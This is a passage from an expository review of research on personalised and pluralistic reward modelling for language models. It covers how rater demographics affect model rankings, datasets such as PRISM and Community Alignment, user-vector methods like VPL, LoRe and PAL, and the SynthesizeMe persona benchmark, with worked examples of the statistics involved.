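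How the models ranked depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among US participants, a small Llama model dropped seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversies but less well in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the reverse pattern. Since participants chose their own topics, some differences between groups could reflect what they asked about. The researchers reduced this problem by using equal numbers of each conversation type. They also found that preferences still differed within clusters of nearly identical questions, including one on whether God exists with seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

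Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the US sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white, or all 45 and over. Each group chose the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less, and groups of men tended to choose worse for people who were not men. Groups of white participants did slightly better than representative groups on the average for the whole population but left non-white participants worse off, a harm the population average alone would not show.

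When the most popular model appeared alongside three others chosen at random, participants picked it at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected from chance, but they still chose one of the other three more than half the time.

These results concern a choice between finished models from 2023, which is cruder than training a reward model on different people's choices. A newer commercial project also found that results depended on who did the rating. Prolific reports in its *Product Updates* that almost 27,000 people compared 29 models and that age was the largest source of disagreement. Prolific sells access to carefully selected participants, so it has an interest in finding that the choice of raters matters.

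### When the answers on offer are too alike

A dataset with detailed profiles can still miss people's tastes if it never gives them a relevant choice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) before building Meta's Community Alignment dataset. For the study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and picked one of four answers to each.

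Each request had four answers. The researchers had prepared two that leaned in opposite directions on some dimension of values and a third that balanced them. The fourth was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers' analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular and rational values, and the other from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

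People in every country differed widely, but almost all of the 21 language models that answered the same requests in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the range the models covered. When a model wrote four answers to a request independently, as is usual, the set included a traditional answer about 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one about 30% of the time. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help.

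The Bradley–Terry model shows why such choices cannot reveal a minority taste. Suppose that a person's score for an answer is q + w × t, where q is its general quality, t is how traditional it is, and w is how much that person values tradition. The gap between two answers is

(q(A) − q(B)) + w × (t(A) − t(B)).

If the two answers are equally secular, the second term is zero for any value of w. A devout person and an atheist who agree about quality will then make the same choices, so collecting more comparisons of such pairs will not distinguish them.

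Choices between answers that differ only slightly provide very little evidence of a person's preferences. If a person with w = 2 compares two answers of equal quality whose t differs by 1, they pick the more traditional answer 88% of the time, and about a dozen such choices would usually be enough to distinguish this preference from chance. If t differs by only 0.1, they pick it 55% of the time, and detecting the preference would take roughly 800 choices, whereas the median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons.

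Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write all four answers together so that they represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53%. Using prompts from PRISM, they then tested whether more varied answers make values easier to learn. They trained a small Llama model with DPO to favour traditional values and compared it with the original model. The trained model won 49% of comparisons when the training answers came from one model sampled in the usual way, 56% when they were PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and 81% when one model had written varied answers together.

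GPT-4o supplied the preferences in this experiment and also judged the results, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method learns real people's preferences. It does show that the old answers carried too little information about these values.

Community Alignment itself uses human choices. Meta hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries through a data-labelling company, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. They made 233,319 comparisons in two waves during 2025, with a median of 67 per person, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Their instructions were to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, which is almost the opposite of the InstructGPT task. The annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a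 single prompt.

Recruitment fell short of the researchers' targets. In India, 69% of annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. The instructions were in English everywhere, which excluded people who don't read it. The researchers offer a subset of 2,215 people balanced for age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it for education and warn against treating it as fully representative.

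In the YouGov survey, the two value dimensions explained little of the difference between countries on these everyday requests, and people within each country varied a great deal. A persona that specifies only nationality would therefore miss most of the variation.

### Training on feedback from different groups

Differences between raters matter for a deployed system only if they affect the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI-26) tested this with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers that a model without safety filtering gave to prompts related to gender, scoring them from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness.

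Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, where effects are usually changes in odds, so they probably don't measure distance on the five-point scale. They are also average shifts, which may leave a group's ranking of the answers unchanged.

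The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on white participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' feedback. Training on women's feedback lowered toxicity by 0.035 compared with training on men's. The paper describes these effects as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

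The groups' feedback clearly had an effect, but "higher emotional awareness" here means higher by GPT-4o-mini's standard, which may be closer to some groups' views than to others'. Group membership was also only a rough guide to individual opinion. Within each group, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Changes in how the researchers prepared the toxicity ratings had larger effects:

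| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity from the untuned model |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings removed | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average rating per answer | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, first rater only | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

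Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But they also found that averaging the ratings performed about as well as keeping every rating, even though an average also hides who disagreed. The benefit could therefore come from retaining the strength of people's judgements and smoothing out errors, rather than from preserving minority views.

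Raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was also smaller, which might account for much of its poor result. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging categories of the five-point ratings. The comparison shows the loss from discarding detail, but people might have answered differently if they had seen only two options.

### Noise, readings and tastes

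Two annotators may choose differently because one of them made a mistake, because they understand the instructions differently, or because they want different things. A persona can capture a lasting difference in taste but cannot predict a mistake. If unclear instructions cause the disagreement, rewriting them may work better than personalising the reward.

There is evidence that instructions and attention account for some disagreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the comparison, but about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed. Discussion can expose an overlooked error or settle what counts as a good summary, but it can also lead people to give way. It would probably do less to resolve a dispute about religion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from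 Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even among labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

Agreement rates alone cannot separate noise from taste. Labellers in the summarization project agreed with each other 72% of the time. One explanation is that they all shared the same preference on every pair and picked the wrong summary 17% of the time. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

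0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72.

Another explanation is that nobody made a mistake, and on every pair 83% of people firmly preferred one summary and 17% the other. This would produce the same rate of agreement. Taking a majority vote of three labellers doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. In the project, this raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and both explanations predict about 78% if the researchers behave like the labellers.

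Asking the same person to judge the same pair twice would help separate noise from stable taste. People would match their own earlier choice only 72% of the time if all the disagreement were noise, and every time if it were all stable taste. Real data would probably fall in between, and the result would set a ceiling on how accurately any persona could predict that person's choices. The two judgements should be far enough apart to limit the effect of memory, and the answers should swap places, since a habit of picking the first answer could otherwise look like a stable preference.

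In Community Alignment and in Ali and colleagues' data, the overlap comes from different people judging the same prompt. This shows how much people disagree, but not how consistent each person is. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt.

Many choices by one person on different prompts give partial evidence of a stable preference. If someone keeps picking the traditional answer across dozens of unrelated requests, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The YouGov survey provides less of this evidence than its size suggests, because each person saw only about seven requests on each value dimension, if the relevant requests were divided evenly. Someone choosing at random between the secular, balanced and traditional answers would typically average about 0.15 above or below the midpoint on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the spread between people must be chance. Checking whether people's averages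 on half the requests predict their averages on the other half would show how much of the spread is stable.

Even a consistent annotator may be following an unusual reading of the instructions. To detect this, researchers would have to clarify the instructions and ask again, or look at the reasons annotators gave. The written explanations in Community Alignment may show whether someone picked a short answer because they preferred it or because they thought the task required it.

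## Experiments with simulated users: reward models with a learned user vector

Simulated users avoid the difficulty of telling real differences in taste from mistakes. A rule or a language model makes the choices instead of a person, so researchers know what each user prefers and can check whether a reward model has recovered it. Much of the early evidence for learned user vectors comes from such simulations. Poddar and colleagues built their own in 2024 because they knew of no large, realistic dataset of choices by people with differing opinions.

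### How variational preference learning infers a vector

Variational preference learning (VPL) infers a vector z from a few of a user's past choices. Users don't have to describe themselves, but the training data must show which choices came from the same person.

A language model first converts each prompt and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the text. For each past choice, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers into one summary. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each summary, then merges them. Together these parts form the encoder, which outputs a probability distribution with a mean and a standard deviation for every number in z. The distribution can therefore represent uncertainty when the past choices reveal little.

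To score a new answer, the model draws z from this distribution, joins it to the answer's embedding and passes both through another small network. The result is r(answer, z), and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two such scores into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the encoder and the scorer together to reduce

loss = −log σ( r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z) ) + λ × D(encoder's distribution, prior).

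The first term is the usual penalty for predicting a choice badly. In the second, the prior is the distribution that the model assumes for a user it knows nothing about, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the prior for one number in z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the encoder gives that number mean m and standard deviation s, then

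D = ½ × ( m² + s² − 1 − log s² ).

The penalty is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, the values the encoder outputs if it has learned nothing about the user. It keeps all users' vectors in the same region, so that developers can train a policy by drawing plausible user vectors from the prior.

If the penalty is too strong, the model learns to ignore the user, which researchers call posterior collapse. In the earlier example of short and detailed answers, knowing a person's camp lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. But a vector that reliably separates two equally common camps adds an average penalty of at least log 2, or 0.69. With λ = 1 and one predicted choice per penalty, the total would be at least 1.02, compared with 0.69 for ignoring the user. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, report that VPL collapsed in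 some of their simulated control tasks, where the environments were large and the tasks long.

Poddar and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 in one of their language experiments and to 0 in the other, UltraFeedback-P. The best-known results for VPL therefore come from an encoder and a scorer with no penalty. These results are evidence that a network can infer a useful vector from a few choices, but they don't test whether the prior helps.

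### Comparable rewards and useful questions

Since choices don't put different users' scores on a common scale, Poddar and colleagues replace each score with a win probability before training a policy:

scaled reward(A, z) = the average of P(A over B, given z) over a set of comparison answers B.

Suppose one user's scores for three answers are 1, 0 and −1, and another's are 20, 0 and −20, a spread 20 times as wide. If we count an answer as winning half the time against itself, the scaled rewards run from 0.30 to 0.70 for the first user and from 0.17 to 0.83 for the second, a spread only 1.6 times as wide. The scaled reward is the Borda count that the model predicts for a single user, so it still depends on which answers the developer puts in the comparison set, but it no longer mixes different people's votes unless they share a vector.

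VPL can also choose which questions to ask a new user. It samples batches of two to eight questions, considers every possible pattern of replies (256 for eight questions), and picks the batch expected to reveal the most about z. A question that everyone answers alike reveals nothing about z. If two types of user are equally common and always give opposite answers to a question, one reply identifies the type, which is one bit of information. If users of each type instead give the other type's answer 10% of the time, the reply gives about half a bit.

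Both techniques were tested only in simulated control tasks. In one, an agent had to reach the coloured goal a user preferred in a maze, and in another, a robot arm had to put a box where the user wanted it. Scaling by win probability gave the highest success rate in the maze. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean worked very badly. For the robot arm, dividing all rewards by the largest worked about as well as scaling by win probability. Choosing questions by information let the maze policy do as well with half as many questions. The researchers suggest that this technique could carry over to language models, but the reduction depends on how much questions differ in informativeness, and a maze with a few possible goals is an easy case.

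### Tests on pets and UltraFeedback

Poddar and colleagues' first test on text used 100 sentences that GPT-4 wrote about each of four animals. Two simulated users both ranked birds first and rabbits last, but they disagreed on whether dogs ranked above cats. Because they agreed on the other five pairings, an aggregate model could score 94.92% overall with only 63.27% on dogs against cats. It beat 50% on that pair because one user's choices were more common than the other's, so it could follow the majority. VPL scored 100%, but its encoder received only past choices between dogs and cats, and one such choice was enough to identify the user.

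UltraFeedback-P is a harder dataset built from UltraFeedback, a public set of about 64,000 pairs of answers with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. In the two-user version, one simulated user always chooses the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. The researchers removed pairs on which the users agreed or had no preference, which left about 4,000 pairs for each user.

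| Test | Aggregate model | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.92% | 95.00% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats | 63.27% | 70.62% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users, GPT-2 | 49.84% | 49.57% | 74.75% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users, Llama 2 | 47.17% | 49.51% | 76.41% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users, GPT-2 | 53.48% | 52.92% | 61.49% |

The filtering leaves only pairs on which the two users disagree. An aggregate model predicts the same choice for both users, so it is right for one and wrong for the other on every pair. Its accuracy is therefore near 50%, and exactly 50% when both users' choices are equally common in the test, even if it perfectly predicts which answers are better in general. Distributional preference learning does no better, because its predictions don't depend on the user either.

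With four users, one for each kind of rating, the researchers removed only the pairs on which all four agreed. Some of the remaining pairs split the users three to one, and an aggregate model that predicts the majority's choice is right 75% of the time on those pairs. This is probably why the aggregate model scored slightly above 50%. The users' past choices were also less informative, since two or more users could agree on them.

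Another experiment helps explain VPL's remaining errors. The researchers trained each kind of model on just one user from the four-user dataset, who judged by honesty, and the aggregate model scored 77.04% and VPL 77.16%. Since there were no other users to confuse this one with, the remaining error must come from predicting honesty ratings from the text. VPL scored nearly as well with two users (74.75%), which suggests that it usually identified the right user. With four users it scored only 61.49%, so telling users apart had probably become the main difficulty.

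The researchers also flipped some of the past choices at test time. VPL still beat the aggregate model when a quarter were wrong, and longer histories helped because they make the user easier to identify. For example, if every past choice separates two users but a quarter of the labels are wrong, a majority vote over eight choices (with ties broken by a coin toss) identifies the user 93% of the time, compared with 75% for one choice. When half the labels were wrong, the history carried no information and VPL did no better than the aggregate model.

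All the past choices came from a small fixed pool of pairs, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey from which each new user answers two to eight questions. They did not show that the encoder could learn from whatever choices a person makes in ordinary conversations.

### Shared features and personal weights

A simpler design gives each user a few weights and applies them to features that all users share:

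r(answer, user) = w₁ × f₁(answer) + w₂ × f₂(answer) + … .

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call this low-rank reward modelling, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) takes a similar approach. "Low-rank" refers to the table of every user's score for every answer, which can be filled in from ten numbers per user and ten per answer if there are only ten features. Recommendation systems have long used the same idea to predict people's ratings of items they haven't seen.

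Suppose the two features are brevity and warmth. Ana gives brevity a weight of 0.9 and warmth 0.1, and Ben gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A short, brusque answer has features (3, 0), and a long, friendly one has features (0, 3).

| User | Score for the short, brusque answer | Score for the long, friendly answer | Predicted chance of choosing the short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 92% |
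| Ben | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 14% |

A third user, Cleo, makes four choices between answers like these and picks the short one three times. The features stay fixed and her weights sum to one, so the only number left to estimate is w, her weight on brevity. The predicted gap is 3w − 3(1 − w) = 6w − 3, and a 75% choice rate corresponds to a gap of 1.1, which gives w = 0.68. The model can then score a kind of answer Cleo has never seen. For example, it predicts a 45% chance that she would choose an answer with features (1, 2) over one with features (2, 0.5).

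Bose and colleagues start from an existing reward model that turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, and learn a linear map from those numbers to a small set of unnamed features. They fit the map and all the training users' weights together by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss. For a new user, they keep the map fixed and fit only that user's weights, whereas VPL runs the user's choices through an encoder trained on other users' choices.

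Bose and colleagues require every user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. This limits how far users' scores can differ in scale, but it also prevents any user from having a negative weight for warmth. To represent someone who dislikes warmth, the model needs a separate feature that rises as warmth falls.

### Prototype users

PAL (Chen et al., 2024) models each user as a mixture of prototypes. Each prototype is an ideal point, a position in the answer embedding space that represents what an imagined typical user would most like to receive. According to Bose and colleagues, a real user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and the reward depends on the distance between that point and the answer after a small network transforms both.

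Suppose that only length matters, and that one prototype prefers answers of 50 words and another prefers 400. A user who is half of each has an ideal length of 225 words and would choose 200 words over either extreme. A low-rank model whose only feature was brevity could not represent this user, because a positive weight on brevity always favours the shortest answer. It would need another feature that peaks at medium length. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point changes with the prompt, and the model uses multiplication instead of distance. Bose and colleagues note that this version is a special case of their own formula.

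*EpiPersona* represents each user with several shared codes, one for each stretch of past feedback, rather than blending them into one point. The model combines these codes with the current conversation before predicting a choice. Two users who want direct answers, one at work and the other while shopping, could share a code. During training, one penalty keeps each inferred persona close to its code, and another encourages even use of all the codes, since otherwise a few could represent everybody.

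Bose and colleagues compared these approaches on PersonalLLM, a dataset with eight language models' answers to each of 10,402 prompts and ten reward models' scores for every answer. They created each simulated user by drawing ten random weights and ranking answers by the weighted sum of the ten scores. They then gave the methods 45 choices from each of 1,000 training users and nine from each of 1,000 new ones. Accuracy across both groups was:

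| Simulated users | Aggregate model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse | 86.4% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| Moderately diverse | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 94.1% |
| Near uniform | 93.2% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 96.0% |

VPL's advantage almost disappeared on new users. With moderately diverse users, it scored 93.9% on those it had trained on but 84.1% on new ones, below the aggregate model's 87.2%. More choices from a new user barely improved VPL's and PAL's predictions, while LoRe's kept improving.

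This test suited LoRe because its users' preferences were weighted sums of a few shared scores. It was also easy for the aggregate model, because each pair set a user's highest-scoring answer against their lowest, and even users with different weights often agree on which of eight answers are very bad. The aggregate model scored 50% on UltraFeedback-P and 86% here mainly because the researchers chose the pairs differently. The difference between VPL's gains on the two tests is therefore weak evidence of whether the method improved or got worse.

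### How varied the users must be

A low-rank model has to learn its features from people's choices, which it can't do if the people are too alike. Suppose the model's estimate of an answer's two features is wrong by −1 on brevity and +9 on warmth. For Ana, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the errors cancel:

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0.

Ana's choices don't reveal the mistake, and neither would those of a thousand people with the same weights. Ben's score for the answer is wrong by 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 9 = 7, so his choices would reveal it quickly. The error is harmless while everyone is like Ana, but it would make the model's scores badly wrong for a new user like Ben.

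In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) turns this into a condition on the whole population. Together, users' weights must cover every feature direction in which an error could change the best answer for some user. They don't need to vary in other directions, because errors there don't affect which answer is best.

Kang proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for fast learning. When it holds, a simple learner can keep favouring the answers it currently rates highest, and its total regret, the sum of what users lose by getting worse answers than they could have had, stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If the learner uses a fixed dataset instead, halving the remaining error takes only a constant number of extra comparisons. When the condition fails, the total regret of every method in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number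 of rounds.

These guarantees assume that the low-rank form is exact, that the number of users is finite, and that each user's best answer beats the next best by a minimum margin. The last assumption excludes close calls, which may be common in matters of style. A developer also can't check the condition directly, since it concerns users' true weights, but it is still a reason to recruit people with unusual preferences before adding more people with common ones. Their choices help only if the answers they choose between also differ, as Zhang and colleagues' study of near-identical answers showed.

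### Training data without names

VPL and LoRe need data that records which choices came from the same annotator, and many datasets don't include this. Kalra and colleagues propose a method for anonymous data and test it in four simulated control tasks, including driving and kitchen work. They first train an encoder to represent each recorded behaviour as a vector, without using anyone's preferences. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected behaviour's vector from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and the method keeps each direction and its opposite as possible preferences. When a new user makes some choices, the method gives more weight to the directions that predict those choices well.

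Kalra and colleagues report more accurate predictions than VPL with less training compute. But it isn't clear how much the method learns from the crowd's preferences. Reversing a choice flips the sign of the difference vector but leaves it on the same line through zero. The choices can therefore affect the principal directions only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first. If opposing preferences cancel out, that average is close to zero, and the method would find nearly the same directions with random choices. It seems mostly to learn how the available behaviours differ, and to infer preferences from the new user's own choices.

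That would explain how the method avoids Qin and colleagues' impossibility result, because it doesn't need to identify annotator types. One drawback is that a hundred consistent choices produce no more confidence than ten, because the weights depend on how well each direction predicts the new user's choices on average.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, instead use a reward model with several scorers, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. Ordinary training gave all the experts nearly equal weight and made them behave alike, so the researchers added loss terms that favour using few experts per prompt, using all of them across the dataset, and keeping their scores uncorrelated.

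On questions from four broad subject areas, the modified model assigned at least one expert to each area without being given the labels. Of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert, 84.8% came from that expert's area, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary version. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

The researchers personalise the model by retraining only its router on a few examples of the target preferences. With 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.81 points in the modified model and 9.57 points in the ordinary one. Each gain is measured from that model's own starting accuracy, so the difference between the gains doesn't show how far apart the final accuracies were. The experts also specialise by subject, but representing people who disagree about the same recipe question requires experts that differ within a subject.

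### Simulated readers of fiction

Language models can simulate users with richer tastes than a single rating can express. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them to judge short stories, medical summaries and image captions. For stories, they trained 16 versions of a small language model, each to do well on one predefined feature such as imagery, coherence or dialogue. They then used a persona's pairwise choices to estimate how much it valued each feature, and blended the 16 models' parameters in those proportions to produce a policy directly.

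Some personas were language models given a written description of a reader. Others applied a scoring rubric with hidden weights, which the researchers could adjust gradually. In one experiment, they shifted a persona's weights from a "Literary" profile towards a "Genre" profile and built a new blended model at each step. As the feedback moved towards Genre, a judge with the fixed Literary rubric less often preferred the new models' output to that of an equal blend, while a judge with the Genre rubric generally preferred it more often. This is good evidence that the pairwise choices caused the change in style, rather than a general improvement in quality.

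Across the readers simulated from written descriptions, the personalised story models beat the equal blend in 64.3% of decided comparisons after 100 choices and in 76.1% after 500. The same language model, given the same description, made the choices and judged the results, though the advantage persisted when another model judged the stories. The researchers discarded any choice that changed when the order of the two stories was reversed, so the simulated readers were more consistent than the model's raw judgements. The only human evidence comes from one of the researchers, who judged captions while following two of the written descriptions.

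Shen and colleagues also estimated how uncertain the weights were. In simulations that matched their assumptions, 90% uncertainty intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after ten choices. But intervals based on no choices had similar coverage and width. Ten choices can therefore improve the blend while leaving most individual weights almost unknown.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

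Simulations are useful for finding faults in a method because researchers can compare the inferred preferences with the true ones. They can also add users, corrupt a known share of the labels, or change one preference at a time. A method that fails when simulated users follow its assumptions exactly is unlikely to work on more realistic data.

Success is harder to interpret, because the simulated users are built with the structure that the method is designed to find. UltraFeedback-P's users each always apply the same single criterion, PersonalLLM's users are weighted sums of ten scores, and the fiction readers follow a description in every choice. These experiments don't test whether real people's preferences are this stable or fit into so few dimensions. They also can't show whether someone would answer a set of survey questions, or be happier with the assistant afterwards.

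Noise and agreement alone could shrink a large simulated gain. Suppose a personalised model predicts what users truly prefer on contested pairs 75% of the time, against 50% for an aggregate model. If real users pick the answer they like less in 17% of cases, the personalised model's measured accuracy falls to

0.75 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.17 ≈ 66.5%,

while the aggregate model stays at 50%. If only one pair in five is contested, and the two models do equally well on the rest, the overall gain is 0.2 × 16.5, or about 3.3 points. VPL's 2024 scores are best read with this in mind. When Bose and colleagues later tested it on real people's choices, its overall accuracy ranged from about three points above the aggregate model's to one point below.

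## Experiments with real people's choices: reward models that read a written persona

Researchers know what a simulated user prefers because they wrote the rules it follows. With a real user, they can only check whether an inferred persona predicts the person's later choices. Ryan and colleagues built their method, SynthesizeMe, around this check. SynthesizeMe turns a user's past choices into a short written persona, which an LLM judge or a trained reward model reads along with the prompt and the answers.

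### From a handful of choices to a persona

SynthesizeMe first shows a language model one of the user's prompts and the two answers, with no other information about the user. The model suggests one to three things that might be true of this person, then predicts which answer they chose. If the prediction is wrong, the method discards those suggestions.

A wrong explanation can still lead to a correct prediction, so the method adds another check. It repeats the guessing on ten random subsets of the user's choices, puts each set of surviving explanations in a judge's prompt, and keeps the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices, held back for validation.

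A language model then reads the surviving explanations and writes the persona in a single call. The researchers used an automatic optimizer to improve the instructions for this step, keeping the versions that produced personas that most improved predictions for a separate group of users. They optimized the instructions only on PRISM, the dataset that links ratings to profiles of the raters, and found that they also worked on other data.

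Finally, with the persona in the prompt, the method makes another ten random draws from the user's past choices and keeps the examples that best predict the validation choices. The finished prompt contains the persona and these examples.

Mindstone's *SynthesizeMe*, the transcript of a talk on the method, describes a user who asked a chatbot what it thought about abortion and picked the first of two answers. Suppose the first answer set out several positions at length and the second declined to discuss the subject. The language model might guess that this user wants balance, likes long answers or dislikes refusals. All three guesses fit the choice, so this pair alone can't show which are right.

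Suppose a validation pair shows the same user choosing a short, blunt answer about gun control over a long survey of opinions. An explanation based on balance or length would mislead the judge on this pair, while one based on refusals would not. The persona might then describe someone who wants direct answers on controversial subjects, with the abortion choice as an example.

This checking is only as good as the number of choices behind it. The researchers put each user's conversations in order of time and used the first half to write the persona, the next 20% for validation and the last 30% for the test. The median PRISM user in their benchmark has 22 preference pairs, which leaves about four for validation. A set of explanations that predicted no better than a coin toss would get all four right one time in 16. With ten independent sets, the chance that at least one would do so is

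1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

The real sets overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but some personas must have passed by luck.

### What PersonalRewardBench tests

Ryan and colleagues built their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors question two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. For PRISM, they compared every pair of answers at each turn and dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings. They then applied three filters.

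| Data remaining | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions where reasonable people might want different answers | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which five LLM judges did not all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

GPT-4o-mini applied the second filter, which removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers. Its labels matched the researchers' 83% of the time. The third filter was meant to remove pairs with an obvious winner, along with careless or malicious votes. The test group consisted of 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM users.

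The researchers compared SynthesizeMe with several other ways of using information about a person. One judge received eight demographic facts, including age, religion and country of birth. Another received notes that a language model had taken on the user's earlier conversations, in imitation of ChatGPT's memory feature. The trained alternatives were VPL and PAL, which learn user vectors, and group preference optimization (GPO), a small network that predicts a user's next choice from the embeddings of earlier ones. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model:

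| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| Judge given demographics | 54.1% | not available |
| Judge given memory notes | 54.2% | 58.1% |
| SynthesizeMe judge | 55.2% | 61.6% |
| PAL | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| GPO | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 54.9% |
| Aggregate reward model | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| Aggregate model plus personas | 63.1% | 67.3% |
| Aggregate model plus personas and examples | 62.7% | 69.7% |

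The margins of error on PRISM are about 1.2 points for the judges and 1.7 for most of the trained models. On Chatbot Arena they are 4 to 6 points, so many of the differences in that column could be due to chance.

SynthesizeMe improved the plain judge by 2.4 points on PRISM, but an aggregate model given no information about the user scored nine points higher than the improved judge. Adding personas to the aggregate model made no clear difference. In three of the six combinations of model size and dataset, at least one way of adding them helped slightly, but always within the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for LLM judges.

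SynthesizeMe gave judges a small but fairly consistent improvement. With seven more models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, it raised accuracy in 12 of 14 tests. The gains on PRISM ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 points. Both losses were on Chatbot Arena with Gemini 2.5 models, which the researchers suspect had already been trained on that public data.

### Why the aggregate model did so well

The aggregate model had far more usable training examples than the methods that depend on a user's history, so the table doesn't show that ignoring the user works better than modelling them. Because the aggregate model doesn't need a history for each person, it was trained on the unfiltered datasets. These included earlier choices by the people in the test group, though the model learned from them without information about who made them. For the history-based methods, only 280 PRISM users were set aside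 for training.

The combined model had a related handicap because, for much of its training, it received the same input as the aggregate model. The researchers could write SynthesizeMe prompts for only 59% of its PRISM training pairs and 18% of its Chatbot Arena pairs, since the other users had made too few choices.

The last filter also made the test harder for LLM judges in particular. Suppose a judge is right on 65% of all pairs, and that five similar judges agree on 40% of the pairs and are right on 80% of those. Once the researchers remove the pairs on which they agree, the judge's accuracy on the rest is

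(0.65 − 0.4 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 55%.

The judge's score has dropped by ten points, although the judge itself is no worse. The researchers also tested Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five judges that did the filtering. A reward model trained on human votes makes different mistakes from a prompted judge, so the filtering probably removed fewer of the pairs that the reward model would have got right.

Much of what PRISM participants rewarded may also have been common to all of them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) studied 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 answers. The ratings were related to length, formatting and the language of refusals at least as strongly as to measures of the qualities that participants had been asked about. Personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved them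 by 1.11.

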